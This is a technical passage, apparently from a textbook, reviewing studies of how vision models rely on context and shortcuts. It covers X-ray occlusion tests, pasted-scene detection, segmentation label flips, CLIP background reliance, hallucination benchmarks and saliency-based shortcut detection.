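A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, each of which can serve as context for the others, whereas a jaguar photograph has one animal and one background. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for models that write radiology reports. The usual scores compare a whole report with one written by a radiologist, so a model can score well by including what such reports often contain, even if it has not found the evidence in the image.

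SHOVIR uses two collections of X-rays in which boxes mark the location of each finding. It covers selected boxes and compares the model's new report with its original one. Suppose an X-ray shows an enlarged heart and fluid around a lung, and the model reports both. If the model still reports fluid after SHOVIR covers the fluid, SHOVIR counts this as a direct shortcut. If the model stops reporting fluid after SHOVIR covers the heart, even though the fluid is still visible, SHOVIR counts this as a contextual shortcut.

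Ruffini and colleagues tested eight models and found that shortcut behaviour varied greatly with both the model and the dataset. The models that wrote the best reports did not necessarily rely most on the marked evidence. An overall report score can therefore miss a weakness that shows up when the evidence is covered.

Heart failure can cause both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, so a doctor might reasonably use one to interpret a faint sign of the other. Whether a model that does the same is using a shortcut depends on whether its task is to find visible fluid or to estimate how likely fluid is. The cover itself could also change the report, for the reasons described above.

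Lotfinia and colleagues added a control to measure the effect of the cover itself. For 452 questions about findings that were present, they blacked out the box a radiologist had drawn around the finding. As the control, they blacked out an equally large area elsewhere, usually the matching position on the other side of the chest. The table shows how often blacking out an area changed a correct answer. The first three models take images and text, and RAD-DINO is the image-only classifier.

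| Model | Answers changed when the finding was covered | Answers changed when another area was covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Covering the marked area changed 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers, but covering another area changed 13.5%, so most of the effect could come from a general sensitivity to black rectangles. Without this control, the model would appear to have relied on the marked area for the full 17.5%. For the other two models that take text, covering the marked area had a much larger effect than covering another area.

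The control can also remove evidence. Fluid within the lungs often affects both sides, so covering the opposite side may hide part of the same condition. For this finding, the control changed between 33% and 58% of the correct answers from the three models that take text. When Lotfinia and colleagues moved the control to a far corner of the image, it changed between 3% and 10% of these models' answers across all findings. But a corner is a less demanding comparison, because it may contain nothing the models use.

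Most correct answers stayed the same when the finding was covered, but this doesn't prove they were all shortcut predictions. Some X-rays had several boxes for the same finding, and the test covered only one. A finding can also extend beyond its box. RAD-DINO was the most accurate of the four models at classifying findings as present or absent, yet its answers changed least. The evidence it used may have been spread over a wider area, or its scores may have fallen too little to change its answers.

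A model can also give the same answer after the finding is covered because it doesn't need the image. A language model that received only the question was right on 91.8% of the 452 questions, because it nearly always answered "yes" and every finding was present. Covering the finding therefore can't show whether a model that still reports the disease is relying on the rest of the X-ray or on a habit learned from text. Replacing the whole X-ray with one from a patient without the disease helps distinguish the two, because a model that answers from the text alone would give the same answer. RAD-DINO and the three models that take text changed between 48% and 60% of their correct answers in such a test, so they did use the images, but the test doesn't show which parts they used.

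### Adding a marker

Adding something small to an image leaves no gap to fill. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used this approach on CIFAR-10 in *Stable but Wrong*. They trained a network on ordinary images, then continued training it with a faint square, 4 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner of every car picture. The square covered less than 2% of the image and was connected with cars only because the researchers had put it there.

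To measure how much the network relied on the square, they took 9,000 test images of things other than cars and ran each one with and without it:

marker sensitivity = share of images whose predicted label changes when the marker is added

The average sensitivity was 33.5%, or about 3,000 of the 9,000 images. Before the same networks had seen any marked cars, it was 1.2%, or about 110 images. The square had little effect until training linked it to cars, which is strong evidence that the later networks used it as context and were not just disturbed by an added square. The measure counts every change of label, including changes to a class other than "car".

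Zhang and colleagues chose a brightness for the square that raised sensitivity by at least 30 percentage points in trial runs, so the 33.5% doesn't measure how common such shortcuts are in ordinary models. A square half as bright raised sensitivity by 12.7 points, and one 50% brighter raised it by 41.8 points.

The networks also labelled only 48.3% of cars without the square correctly. To weaken the link between the square and the label "car", Zhang and colleagues trained them further on a small set of extra pictures. Half were ordinary cars, and half were other objects with the square added and their true labels kept. With 50 extra pictures, marker sensitivity fell from 33.5% to about 10%, and accuracy on cars rose to 80.5%. With the same 50 pictures but no squares, sensitivity fell by only 8.7 points. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore came from showing the networks that the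 square didn't always mean "car".

This test requires the tester to know which marker to add, so it would work for a hospital's printed letters or a photographer's signature, but not for a cue that nobody has noticed. A model with low sensitivity to one marker may still rely on another.

Instead of editing images, testers can sometimes find real ones that break the suspected link. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays in which every patient with an enlarged heart was X-rayed from front to back and every healthy patient from back to front. The network was right on 98.2% of new images that followed this pattern but only 39.6% of those that reversed it. Because the task had only two possible answers, accuracy below 50% means the network usually gave the answer that had gone with the X-ray's direction in training.

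The reversed images contained no black patches or pasted edges, so missingness bias can't explain the result. But they showed different patients, and the direction of the X-ray also changes how the object looks. A heart looks larger in an X-ray taken from front to back because it is further from the detector. Some of the errors may have come from the apparent size of the heart rather than from other signs of how the hospital took the image.

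## Context dependence in detection, segmentation and vision-language models

A classifier labels a whole image, whereas an object detector must also locate each object and can miss one entirely. Detectors propose boxes that may contain an object, give each box a label and a score, and discard boxes that score below a threshold. A detector has found a cow if one of the remaining boxes has the right label and overlaps the cow's true box enough. Usually, the area shared by the two boxes must be at least half of the total area they cover.

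Context can therefore cause three kinds of error. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.25. A cow that scores 0.60 on grass may score only 0.15 on sand, so the detector misses it. A brown rock that scores 0.10 on a beach may score 0.30 in a pasture, so the detector reports a cow that isn't there. The detector may also draw a good box around the cow on sand but label it "camel", which is the only one of the three errors that resembles a classifier's mistake.

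### Moving objects into other scenes

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors on edited versions of 4,952 COCO photographs. In some versions, they rotated, resized or moved one object within its photograph and filled the gap with a generative program. In others, they replaced the background with a plain colour, a gradient or blurry noise. They also pasted objects into photographs of other places, after softening the objects' edges and adjusting their brightness to the new surroundings.

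Edits within the original photograph are the least informative about context. Rotation lowered accuracy the most, but rotation also changes how the object looks, and shrinking an object removes detail. When Zlotnikov and colleagues only moved the object, the detectors kept 94% of their average precision.

For the pasted scenes, the researchers needed a measure of how well an object and a place go together. They used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often the two appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

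NPMI = ln[P(object and place) / (P(object) × P(place))] / −ln P(object and place)

The score is −1 if the two never appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither appears without the other. Suppose that among 10,000 photographs, 100 contain a pizza, 20 show a pizzeria and 16 show both. Chance predicts 0.2 photographs with both, so the pair is 80 times as common as expected, and the score is ln(80) / −ln(0.0016) = 0.68. The actual scores for pizza were 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a zen garden.

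These scores are based on the objects that another detector, YOLO-World, detected in about 1.8 million photographs of places. If YOLO-World itself detects pizzas more easily in pizzerias, the scores overstate the link between the two.

The main test took photographs with a single labelled object and placed new backgrounds behind the object, using only backgrounds in which no objects could be detected. The table shows how the results differed from those on the original photographs, averaged over the range of compatibility.

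| Detector | Missed detections | False detections | All predictions | Average precision kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% | 81% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% | 87% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% | 89% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% | 78% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% | 93% |

The increases in missed detections are relative, so they can be large for a detector that originally missed few objects. Going from 4 missed objects in 100 to 13 would be an increase of 225%. Average precision can fall only slightly despite such a change. YOLO26M kept 93% of its average precision even though it missed more than twice as many objects.

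The detectors may have made fewer predictions and fewer false detections mainly because the researchers chose new backgrounds without detectable objects, rather than because of compatibility. An ordinary photograph contains many things that a detector might mistake for an object. The choice of backgrounds can't explain why the detectors missed more of the pasted objects.

Pasting itself could have caused some of the misses, as in the background swaps described earlier. To test this, the researchers divided the pasted scenes into five groups by compatibility and measured how often the detectors produced any candidate for the object, meaning a box with enough overlap and a score of at least 0.01. This rate fell by 22.5% in the least compatible group but only 3.6% in the middle group. The pasting procedure was the same in both, so most of the loss in the least compatible group probably came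 from the scene.

Among objects that still had a candidate, the average score fell by only 3.3% in the least compatible group and hardly changed in the others. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that an unusual context mainly stops candidates from forming, rather than lowering their scores. Lowering the threshold recovered only some of the missed objects, which supports this view. But the distinction depends partly on the score cut-off for candidates, because a candidate whose score falls from 0.30 to 0.005 counts as missing and drops out of the average.

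In the most compatible scenes, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 9.9%, more than in the middle group. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn the particular lighting, sizes and positions that objects have in a familiar place, and that a pasted object often doesn't match them.

A similar pattern appeared in unedited COCO photographs. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more of the least compatible fifth of objects than of the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% more of the most compatible fifth. Pasting can't explain this, but differences between the objects in each group might. Cups in a kitchen, for example, may be smaller or more often hidden than cups elsewhere. The edited scenes are therefore better evidence that context causes misses.

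### Objects without their usual neighbours

Neighbouring objects are also context, and ContextShift's main test left them out. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied NPMI to pairs of objects in COCO. Toasters, for example, often appear with microwaves, rarely with cars and never with giraffes. For each type of object, the study compared photographs containing its typical neighbours with photographs containing atypical ones, and excluded any that had both.

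Every model tested this way did better with typical neighbours. The gap was 5.4 points for the larger version of a detector called Co-DINO and 9.5 for the smaller one. It was 6.3 points for Grounding DINO, a detector that takes object names as text, and 8.6 for a simple classifier trained on the output of DINOv3, a self-supervised model. It was 9.5 points for CLIP and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a similar model. The scores measure different tasks, so these figures don't show that CLIP depends more on neighbours than the detectors do. OpenCLIP was trained on about five times as many image-caption pairs as CLIP, so more data did not close the gap, though the two training sets also differ in content.

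These gaps are consistent with ContextShift, which found the best results at intermediate compatibility. Gairola and colleagues compared only the two extremes, and ContextShift also found better results for the most compatible scenes than for the least compatible ones.

Photographs with typical and atypical neighbours may also differ in other ways, such as object size. To control for this, the researchers generated STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 realistic scenes. Each scene has a main object and up to five neighbours, either all typical or all atypical. A version of DINOv3 trained further on COCO scored about 91 or 92 out of 100 when the main object was alone. It scored 88.6 with four typical neighbours and 48.0 with four atypical ones, so crowding alone can't explain the lower score.

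To check whether the strange scenes were just badly drawn, Gairola and colleagues asked people to list everything they could identify in an earlier version of the images. People named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it was alone and 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in COCO's training photographs. For the DINOv3 model, the figures were 98.0% and 67.0%. People could recognise the objects, so the model's drop came from the way it handled the combination.

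Pasting extra objects into the training images nearly removed DINOv3's average gap on the generated scenes. XPaste, which chooses these objects without regard to what is already in the picture, reduced the gap from 22.2 points to −0.7, and a new version that favours atypical combinations reduced it to −0.8. On real photographs, the two methods reduced the gap from 5.5 points to 4.1 and 3.9, respectively. Almost all of the benefit for this model therefore came from pasting itself rather than from the preference for atypical combinations.

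### Backgrounds in adapted detectors

Domain adaptation prepares a model for a new setting, often by training it on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. It can improve accuracy in the target domain without making the model rely less on context.

Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, examined detectors trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. They ran two copies of a detector on the same image. In one copy, they removed the internal signals, or activations, that came from one type of region, such as the road. They then calculated

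drop rate = number of detections that changed / number of labelled objects

If an image set contains 100 labelled cars and removing the road changes 20 detections, the drop rate is 0.20. Most object types in Cityscapes were strongly linked to the road, and removing it affected small vehicles most. Some of the effect may be a form of missingness bias.

A detector trained to find three kinds of vehicle in Cityscapes had an average precision of 53.7 on Cityscapes images, 37.8 on images with simulated fog, and 41.1 on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. Son and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the changed background, but fog also hides the vehicles, and simulated cars don't look quite like real ones.

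Missed detections alone don't show why a detector failed. *VFM4SDG* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied increasingly strong simulated weather and style changes to test images for a detector trained on clear daytime scenes. Missed detections rose steadily, while confusion between classes stayed low. ContextShift also found more missed detections, even though the objects remained clearly visible.

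Son and colleagues also trained a detector on images with random patches removed, which raised its average precision in fog from 51.2 to 53.6 and weakened its links to the background. The links were stronger in ALDI++, a detector adapted using foggy images. The researchers suggest that fog hides the objects, so adaptation makes the detector rely more on their surroundings. This reliance would help as long as the target images keep the same link between vehicles and roads, as in Li's model of helpful and harmful context.

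Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, tried to keep object and background apart inside the network. Many networks use pooling, which summarises a small window of activations as one number. Max pooling keeps the largest value, so at the edge of a car it may keep a value from the road. Mask pooling uses an outline of the objects and takes the average of whichever part fills more of the window:

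- If at least half of the window is object, use the average of the object values.
- Otherwise, use the average of the background values.

Suppose a window has five car positions with a value of 2 each and four road positions with a value of 8 each. Max pooling gives 8, which comes from the road, while mask pooling gives 2.

The researchers trained ordinary and mask-pooling versions of a ResNet-based detector on Cityscapes and compared them with ALDI++. They tested all three on Cityscapes, on a version with simulated fog, and on KITTI, a separate set of real street photographs. They also pasted the objects onto random backgrounds unrelated to roads. The table gives average precision.

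| Test images | Ordinary detector | Mask pooling | ALDI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 65.4 | 73.6 | 70.1 |
| Cityscapes with fog | 53.8 | 63.4 | 67.6 |
| KITTI | 44.7 | 59.8 | 48.0 |
| Cityscapes objects on random backgrounds | 43.1 | 59.8 | 50.7 |
| KITTI objects on random backgrounds | 31.3 | 45.2 | 31.7 |

On Cityscapes objects, random backgrounds lowered the ordinary detector's score by 22.3 points, ALDI++'s by 19.4 and the mask-pooling detector's by 13.8. ALDI++ did best in fog, which was included in its adaptation data, but on KITTI it lost most of its advantage over the ordinary detector.

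In another test, Son and colleagues multiplied the background activations by factors from 0.5 to 2.75. On KITTI, average precision varied by 24.5 points for ALDI++ and 16.9 for mask pooling. On foggy images, the ranges were nearly equal, at 8.6 and 8.9 points. The published comparison leaves out the ordinary detector, so it can't show how much stability mask pooling added.

A more serious problem is that the mask-pooling detector received the true outlines of the objects during testing as well as training. These outlines reveal where the objects are, which is part of what a detector is supposed to find. Enlarging or shrinking the outlines by about 10% reduced average precision on Cityscapes from 73.6 to 65.6 and 64.0, close to the ordinary detector's 65.4. Errors of about 20% reduced it to 53.8 and 49.0. The gains could therefore come from the information in the outlines, and they would disappear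 if a segmentation program drew the outlines slightly wrong.

The KITTI test involves a real domain change, from one collection of street photographs to another. The ordinary detector lost 20.7 points, but the cameras and traffic changed along with the background, so the test doesn't show how much of the loss came from context. The other changes in these experiments, like the edits in ContextShift, were artificial.

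### When the outline is right but the label is wrong

Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, so a model can trace an animal accurately and still name it wrongly. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) studied this error with Waterbirds and with COCO photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, the animal and its setting were unrelated. In another of the same size, each kind of animal appeared with its assigned setting in 95% of images, so most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. The test images contained every combination of animal and setting equally often.

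The researchers divided the pixels of each animal into those with the right label, those with the other animal's label and those labelled as background. The second group gives the flip rate:

flip rate = animal pixels with the other animal's label / all animal pixels

If a dog covers 1,000 pixels and the model labels 850 of them "dog", 100 "cat" and 50 "background", the flip rate is 10% and the model misses another 5%. The table shows the results for a ResNet-based model with ordinary training.

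| Test images | Animal and setting agree in training | Right animal | Other animal | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50% | 91.6% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Waterbirds | 95% | 83.4% | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 50% | 80.6% | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 95% | 77.4% | 11.6% | 10.9% |

The stronger link between animal and setting more than doubled the label-flip rate on Waterbirds, while the share of pixels lost to the background rose much less. The flip rate rose for both networks under all four training methods on Waterbirds, but for only six of the eight combinations on cats and dogs. Because the researchers controlled the link and kept the test images the same, the Waterbirds results are strong evidence that the link caused more label flips. However, the experiment changed only how often the animal and setting agree, so it didn't test a real change of domain.

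Achara and colleagues then replaced the background of the test images with a uniform colour. Models trained with the stronger link still tended to flip more labels, especially on Waterbirds. The link had therefore affected how the models responded to the animals too, perhaps because it made learning to distinguish them less necessary. When the researchers covered the animal instead, the models still located it accurately in Waterbirds, but the uniform fill left a bird-shaped gap.

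These errors differ from those in ContextShift, where detectors mainly missed objects. The design of the two datasets may explain part of the difference. In Waterbirds, a water background favours a specific wrong label for a landbird, whereas an unusual place in ContextShift may not favour any other object.

### How much CLIP relies on backgrounds

CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short text for each label and choosing the closest match. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested this ability with CounterAnimal, a set of real photographs divided into a group of animals in common settings and a group in less common ones. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the photographs, gives polar bears on grass as an example of the second group.

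Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models of various designs, trained on various datasets, were less accurate on images with unusual backgrounds. They also found that these backgrounds had little effect on ImageNet models, and that larger CLIP models and better training data reduced the loss of accuracy.

The comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models may be unfair, however. According to *Concept Regions Matter*, CounterAnimal divides its photographs by how accurately CLIP classifies them. Choosing images that CLIP classifies badly tends to make it look worse than models that were not used to choose them. Wang and colleagues similarly criticise earlier tests, which targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models.

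The accuracy gap may also overstate the role of the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on misleading backgrounds can't be the only cause of the gap. *Concept Regions Matter* reaches a similar conclusion. It groups similar patches of an image, blocks each group in turn and measures how much the match with the predicted label weakens. It counts an error as background-driven if the patches that matter most lie mainly outside the animal.

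By this measure, the background caused 6.23% of errors in the easier group and 7.26% in the harder one. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easier images and 46.6% of the harder ones, so background-driven errors affected about 2.0% and 3.4% of all images in the respective groups. These errors account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

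That calculation could understate the effect of context. Suppose CLIP can't distinguish a jaguar from a cheetah by its coat, but usually predicts "jaguar" when the background is a forest. On an unusual background, CLIP may predict "cheetah" from the coat alone. The test would count this error as due to the animal, although the missing forest caused it. Testing the same jaguar on both backgrounds would show whether the background changed the prediction.

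A second dataset in *Concept Regions Matter*, called COVAR, comes closer to such a test. An image-editing program placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 types of background, producing 33,000 images. One common version of CLIP was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Part of it may come from changes the program made to the objects, rather than from the new backgrounds.

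COVAR also includes versions with smaller objects. Across 18 CLIP-like models, the background accounted for 14% to 36% of errors on the new backgrounds, but 28% to 51% when the objects were also smaller. The share rose in every model. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour cues that cover more of the image.

CounterAnimal's change in background is natural, since nobody edited its photographs, whereas COVAR's changes are artificial. But CLIP was trained on a very broad collection of web images, so testing it on CounterAnimal doesn't measure a shift from one identifiable source domain to another.

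### Perception, expectation and misleading questions

Vision-language models that answer questions may report an object that isn't in the image, an error known as hallucination. A model could do this because it recognises objects poorly, because the object usually appears in such scenes, or because the question implies that the object is present.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, designed a benchmark called HalluScope to separate these causes. It asks four questions about each COCO photograph. For a baseball scene, they are:

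1. Does the image contain a baseball bat? (It does.)
2. Is a statue present? (It isn't, and it has no connection with the scene.)
3. Does the image contain a baseball cap? (It doesn't, though one would be plausible.)
4. What logo appears on the batter's baseball cap? (There is no cap.)

The first two questions test perception. For the third, the researchers measured how strongly each candidate object was associated with everything visible in the photograph, then chose the highest-scoring one that their checking programs judged absent. The fourth question presupposes that this object is present, and a correct answer must reject that assumption. The table shows the share of correct answers on one of the benchmark's two sets of 3,000 images.

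| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Misleading question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

The cleanest comparison is between the second and third questions, because the right answer to both is "no" and a general tendency to say "yes" would lower both scores. Accuracy was 11 to 37 points lower for plausible objects than for unrelated ones, which suggests that the models often relied on which objects usually appear together. Misleading questions lowered accuracy by a further 17 to 48 points.

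Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models' vision was generally reliable and that expectations, especially those introduced by the question, caused most of the errors. Perception wasn't equally good everywhere, though, since Molmo was right about unrelated absent objects only 76.5% of the time on the second set of images. All five models are small, so the figures don't describe the strongest current systems.

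Plausible objects can also be harder to rule out visually, since a batter's helmet looks more like a cap than like a statue. The programs that checked for absent objects may also have missed a real cap, and the benchmark would then mark a correct "yes" as wrong. That mistake is more likely for objects that belong in the scene. The fourth question differs from the third in form as well as in what it presupposes. It asks for a description instead of a yes or no, and another language model judges the answer.

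HalluScope does not change the domain or alter its photographs, so it shows which kinds of question models get wrong, but not which visible object led a model to report one that was absent. Removing the bat from the baseball photograph and asking about the cap again would test whether the bat prompted the answer.

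## Looking inside the model for the evidence it used

Attribution methods score how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. The tester looks at where the high scores fall and does not need to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand, as they would when adding a marker or covering a finding. If a network labels a picture "cow" and the highest scores lie on a fence, the fence is worth testing.

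### Saliency maps and the horse tag

A saliency map displays these scores as a heat map over the image. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the label's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, weights each pattern detector in one of the network's late layers by its effect on the label's score. It then adds up the weighted responses at each position and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

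Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score itself. It starts at the output and works back through the network, and each unit shares what it holds among the units that feed it:

share passed from unit j to unit i = (contribution of i to j / all contributions to j) × share held by j

If a unit holds 6 points of the "cow" score and received contributions of 2 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 4 points back to the first and 2 to the second. At the end, the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

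Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used this method to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small edge patterns across the image and applies a linear rule to the summary. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The neural network was better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.1% against 60.0%, but on horses the two were almost level at 81.6% and 80.5%.

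The heat maps suggested why the older Fisher vector classifier did so well on horses. Its maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text naming their source, while the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. Editing the images confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the text. Cutting out the text greatly lowered its "horse" score and left the network's almost unchanged. When the researchers pasted the text onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

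Nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups them:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Cluster the maps, so that those with similar patterns fall into one group.
4. Look for a large jump in the clustering's eigenvalues, which indicates that the groups are well separated.
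5. Have a person inspect each group.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse pictures: horses with riders, source text in portrait pictures, source text in landscape pictures, and wooden hurdles or other riding equipment. It also found a shortcut in the neural network that nobody had noticed when checking the maps by hand. The researchers had padded each photograph to a square by repeating its border pixels, which usually produced plain blue strips in aeroplane pictures. The network used those strips to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the padding strongly affected its output.

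Both shortcuts appear in a predictable part of the frame, which makes their heat maps easy to group. A shortcut whose position varies between pictures may not form a cluster. A person also has to judge what each cluster means, since hurdles, for example, are context for a horse classifier but a core feature for a classifier of equestrian sports.

### When nobody knows what to look for

The source text was easy to recognise as a shortcut once a map had highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not know it existed. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

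They first checked whether each network had learned the shortcut. They took images that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the tag, stripes or blur, and measured the percentage that the network then assigned to that class. They classified a network as a shortcut model if this figure was above 85%, and as an ordinary model if it was below 10% for every shortcut and class.

They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The table gives the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. The middle column covers three gradient-based methods, and the last covers guided backpropagation, a variant that passes back only positive signals.

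| Maps compared | A useful method would give | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | high similarity | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | low similarity | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model against ordinary model, both on untagged images | low similarity | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

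When the tag was in the picture, the shortcut model's maps highlighted it. The ordinary model's maps highlighted it only somewhat less, even though that model barely responded to the tag. A highlighted marker can therefore be a false alarm. Background blur was hard to detect with any of the methods, even when the tester knew about it.

The bottom row represents a developer who has only untagged images. The two models' guided backpropagation maps looked much alike, so they gave no warning. The maps from the gradient methods looked fairly different, which seems more promising, but a developer usually has no ordinary model for comparison, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't show a tag. Two ordinary models trained separately might also produce different maps, so the low similarity figures alone don't show that the maps give a usable warning.

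Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw an explanation, whether or not it was a saliency map. The explanations made people less confident in the model but didn't lead them to reject it.

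Participants who had been told about possible shortcuts still gave it a 3 when using saliency maps. Only those using TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, lowered their median rating to 2. TCAV can't detect reliance on a concept that nobody has thought to supply.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a follow-up, proposes a common scale for comparing different kinds of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

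A test in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, also gives a better result for Grad-CAM, a method that Adebayo and colleagues did not include. The test used a network trained to associate a white square in the corner with cars. The brightest point of a gradient map fell on that corner for 96% of images with the square and 56% of images without it. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 100% and 92%.

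The textbook concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the marker is missing. A map that repeatedly highlights an empty corner is a useful warning that the network relies on a shortcut, at least when the shortcut always appears in the same place. The map is less useful for explaining a single prediction, because the corner contains no evidence for the answer, except perhaps the marker's absence.

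### Attention to the background without a harmful shortcut

Testers often treat high importance scores for the background as a sign that a model has learned a shortcut. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, tested this assumption on traffic signs for automated driving. They generated six sets of synthetic images, each with 82 kinds of German sign. Three sets placed signs in their usual surroundings, with wildlife warnings on country roads, for example, and the other three placed them in random surroundings. Within each group of three, the sets differed in how much the camera angle varied.

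Because the images were synthetic, the researchers had an exact outline, or mask, of every sign. They used it to calculate

pixel ratio = positive scores inside the sign / all positive scores in the image

A ratio of 0.8 means that 80% of the positive evidence lies on the sign. The scores come from Grad-CAM and from Kernel SHAP, which blacks out many combinations of squares in the image and estimates how much each square adds to the prediction. The table shows the average ratio for two networks trained on signs seen from the front. All the test images had the usual surroundings.

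| Network | Method | Trained with random surroundings | Trained with usual surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Kernel SHAP | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ResNet50 | Kernel SHAP | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Networks trained with the usual surroundings generally had more of their evidence outside the sign, as expected, but the effect was small and Grad-CAM showed the reverse for ConvNeXt-Small. The choice of method made more difference than the training data. For the same ResNet50, Kernel SHAP placed about a quarter of the evidence outside the sign and Grad-CAM placed less than a tenth there. A fixed threshold can therefore give different results for the same network. If a network counted as suspicious when less than 80% of the evidence was inside the sign, this ResNet50 would fail with Kernel SHAP and pass with Grad-CAM.

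The task also affected the ratio. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of only one shape, the Kernel SHAP ratio rose by 0.03 to 0.08, more than the difference between random and usual surroundings. They suggest that a network has to compare a sign's edge with what lies behind it to tell a triangle from a circle, but not when every sign is a triangle. Such a comparison would be a legitimate use of background pixels. But the one-shape networks also had to distinguish only 25 kinds of sign instead of 82, and the easier task may explain some of the rise.

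Reliance on the surroundings did little harm in this experiment. ConvNeXt-Small, trained with the usual surroundings, scored 99.88% on new images of the same kind and 99.80% on images with random surroundings, a difference of about 40 images in 49,200. The network trained with random surroundings also showed about half of that difference. Signs are designed to be easy to recognise, so a harder task could show a larger drop in accuracy at a similar pixel ratio.

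### Removing one token at a time

Vision transformers allow a more direct measurement. They turn each patch of an image into a token, a list of numbers, and can run with a token missing, which largely avoids missingness bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) uses this to look for shortcuts in individual images.

The method first records the network's confidence in the correct label with all 196 tokens present. It then removes one token, records the confidence again, puts the token back and moves on to the next:

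influence of token k = confidence with all tokens − confidence without token k

A human-drawn box around the object divides the tokens into those inside and those outside. Two indices compare the groups:

average index = mean influence outside the box / mean influence inside the box

maximum index = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside the box

Kang and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. The two indices can disagree. Suppose a photograph of a horse has a photographer's signature in one corner. Removing a token inside the horse's box lowers confidence by 0.010 on average and by 0.08 at most. Outside the box, the average fall is 0.002, but removing the token with the signature lowers confidence by 0.12.

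average index = 0.002 / 0.010 = 0.2

maximum index = 0.12 / 0.08 = 1.5

The average index suggests that the network relies on the horse, because most tokens outside the box hardly matter, but the maximum index identifies the signature.

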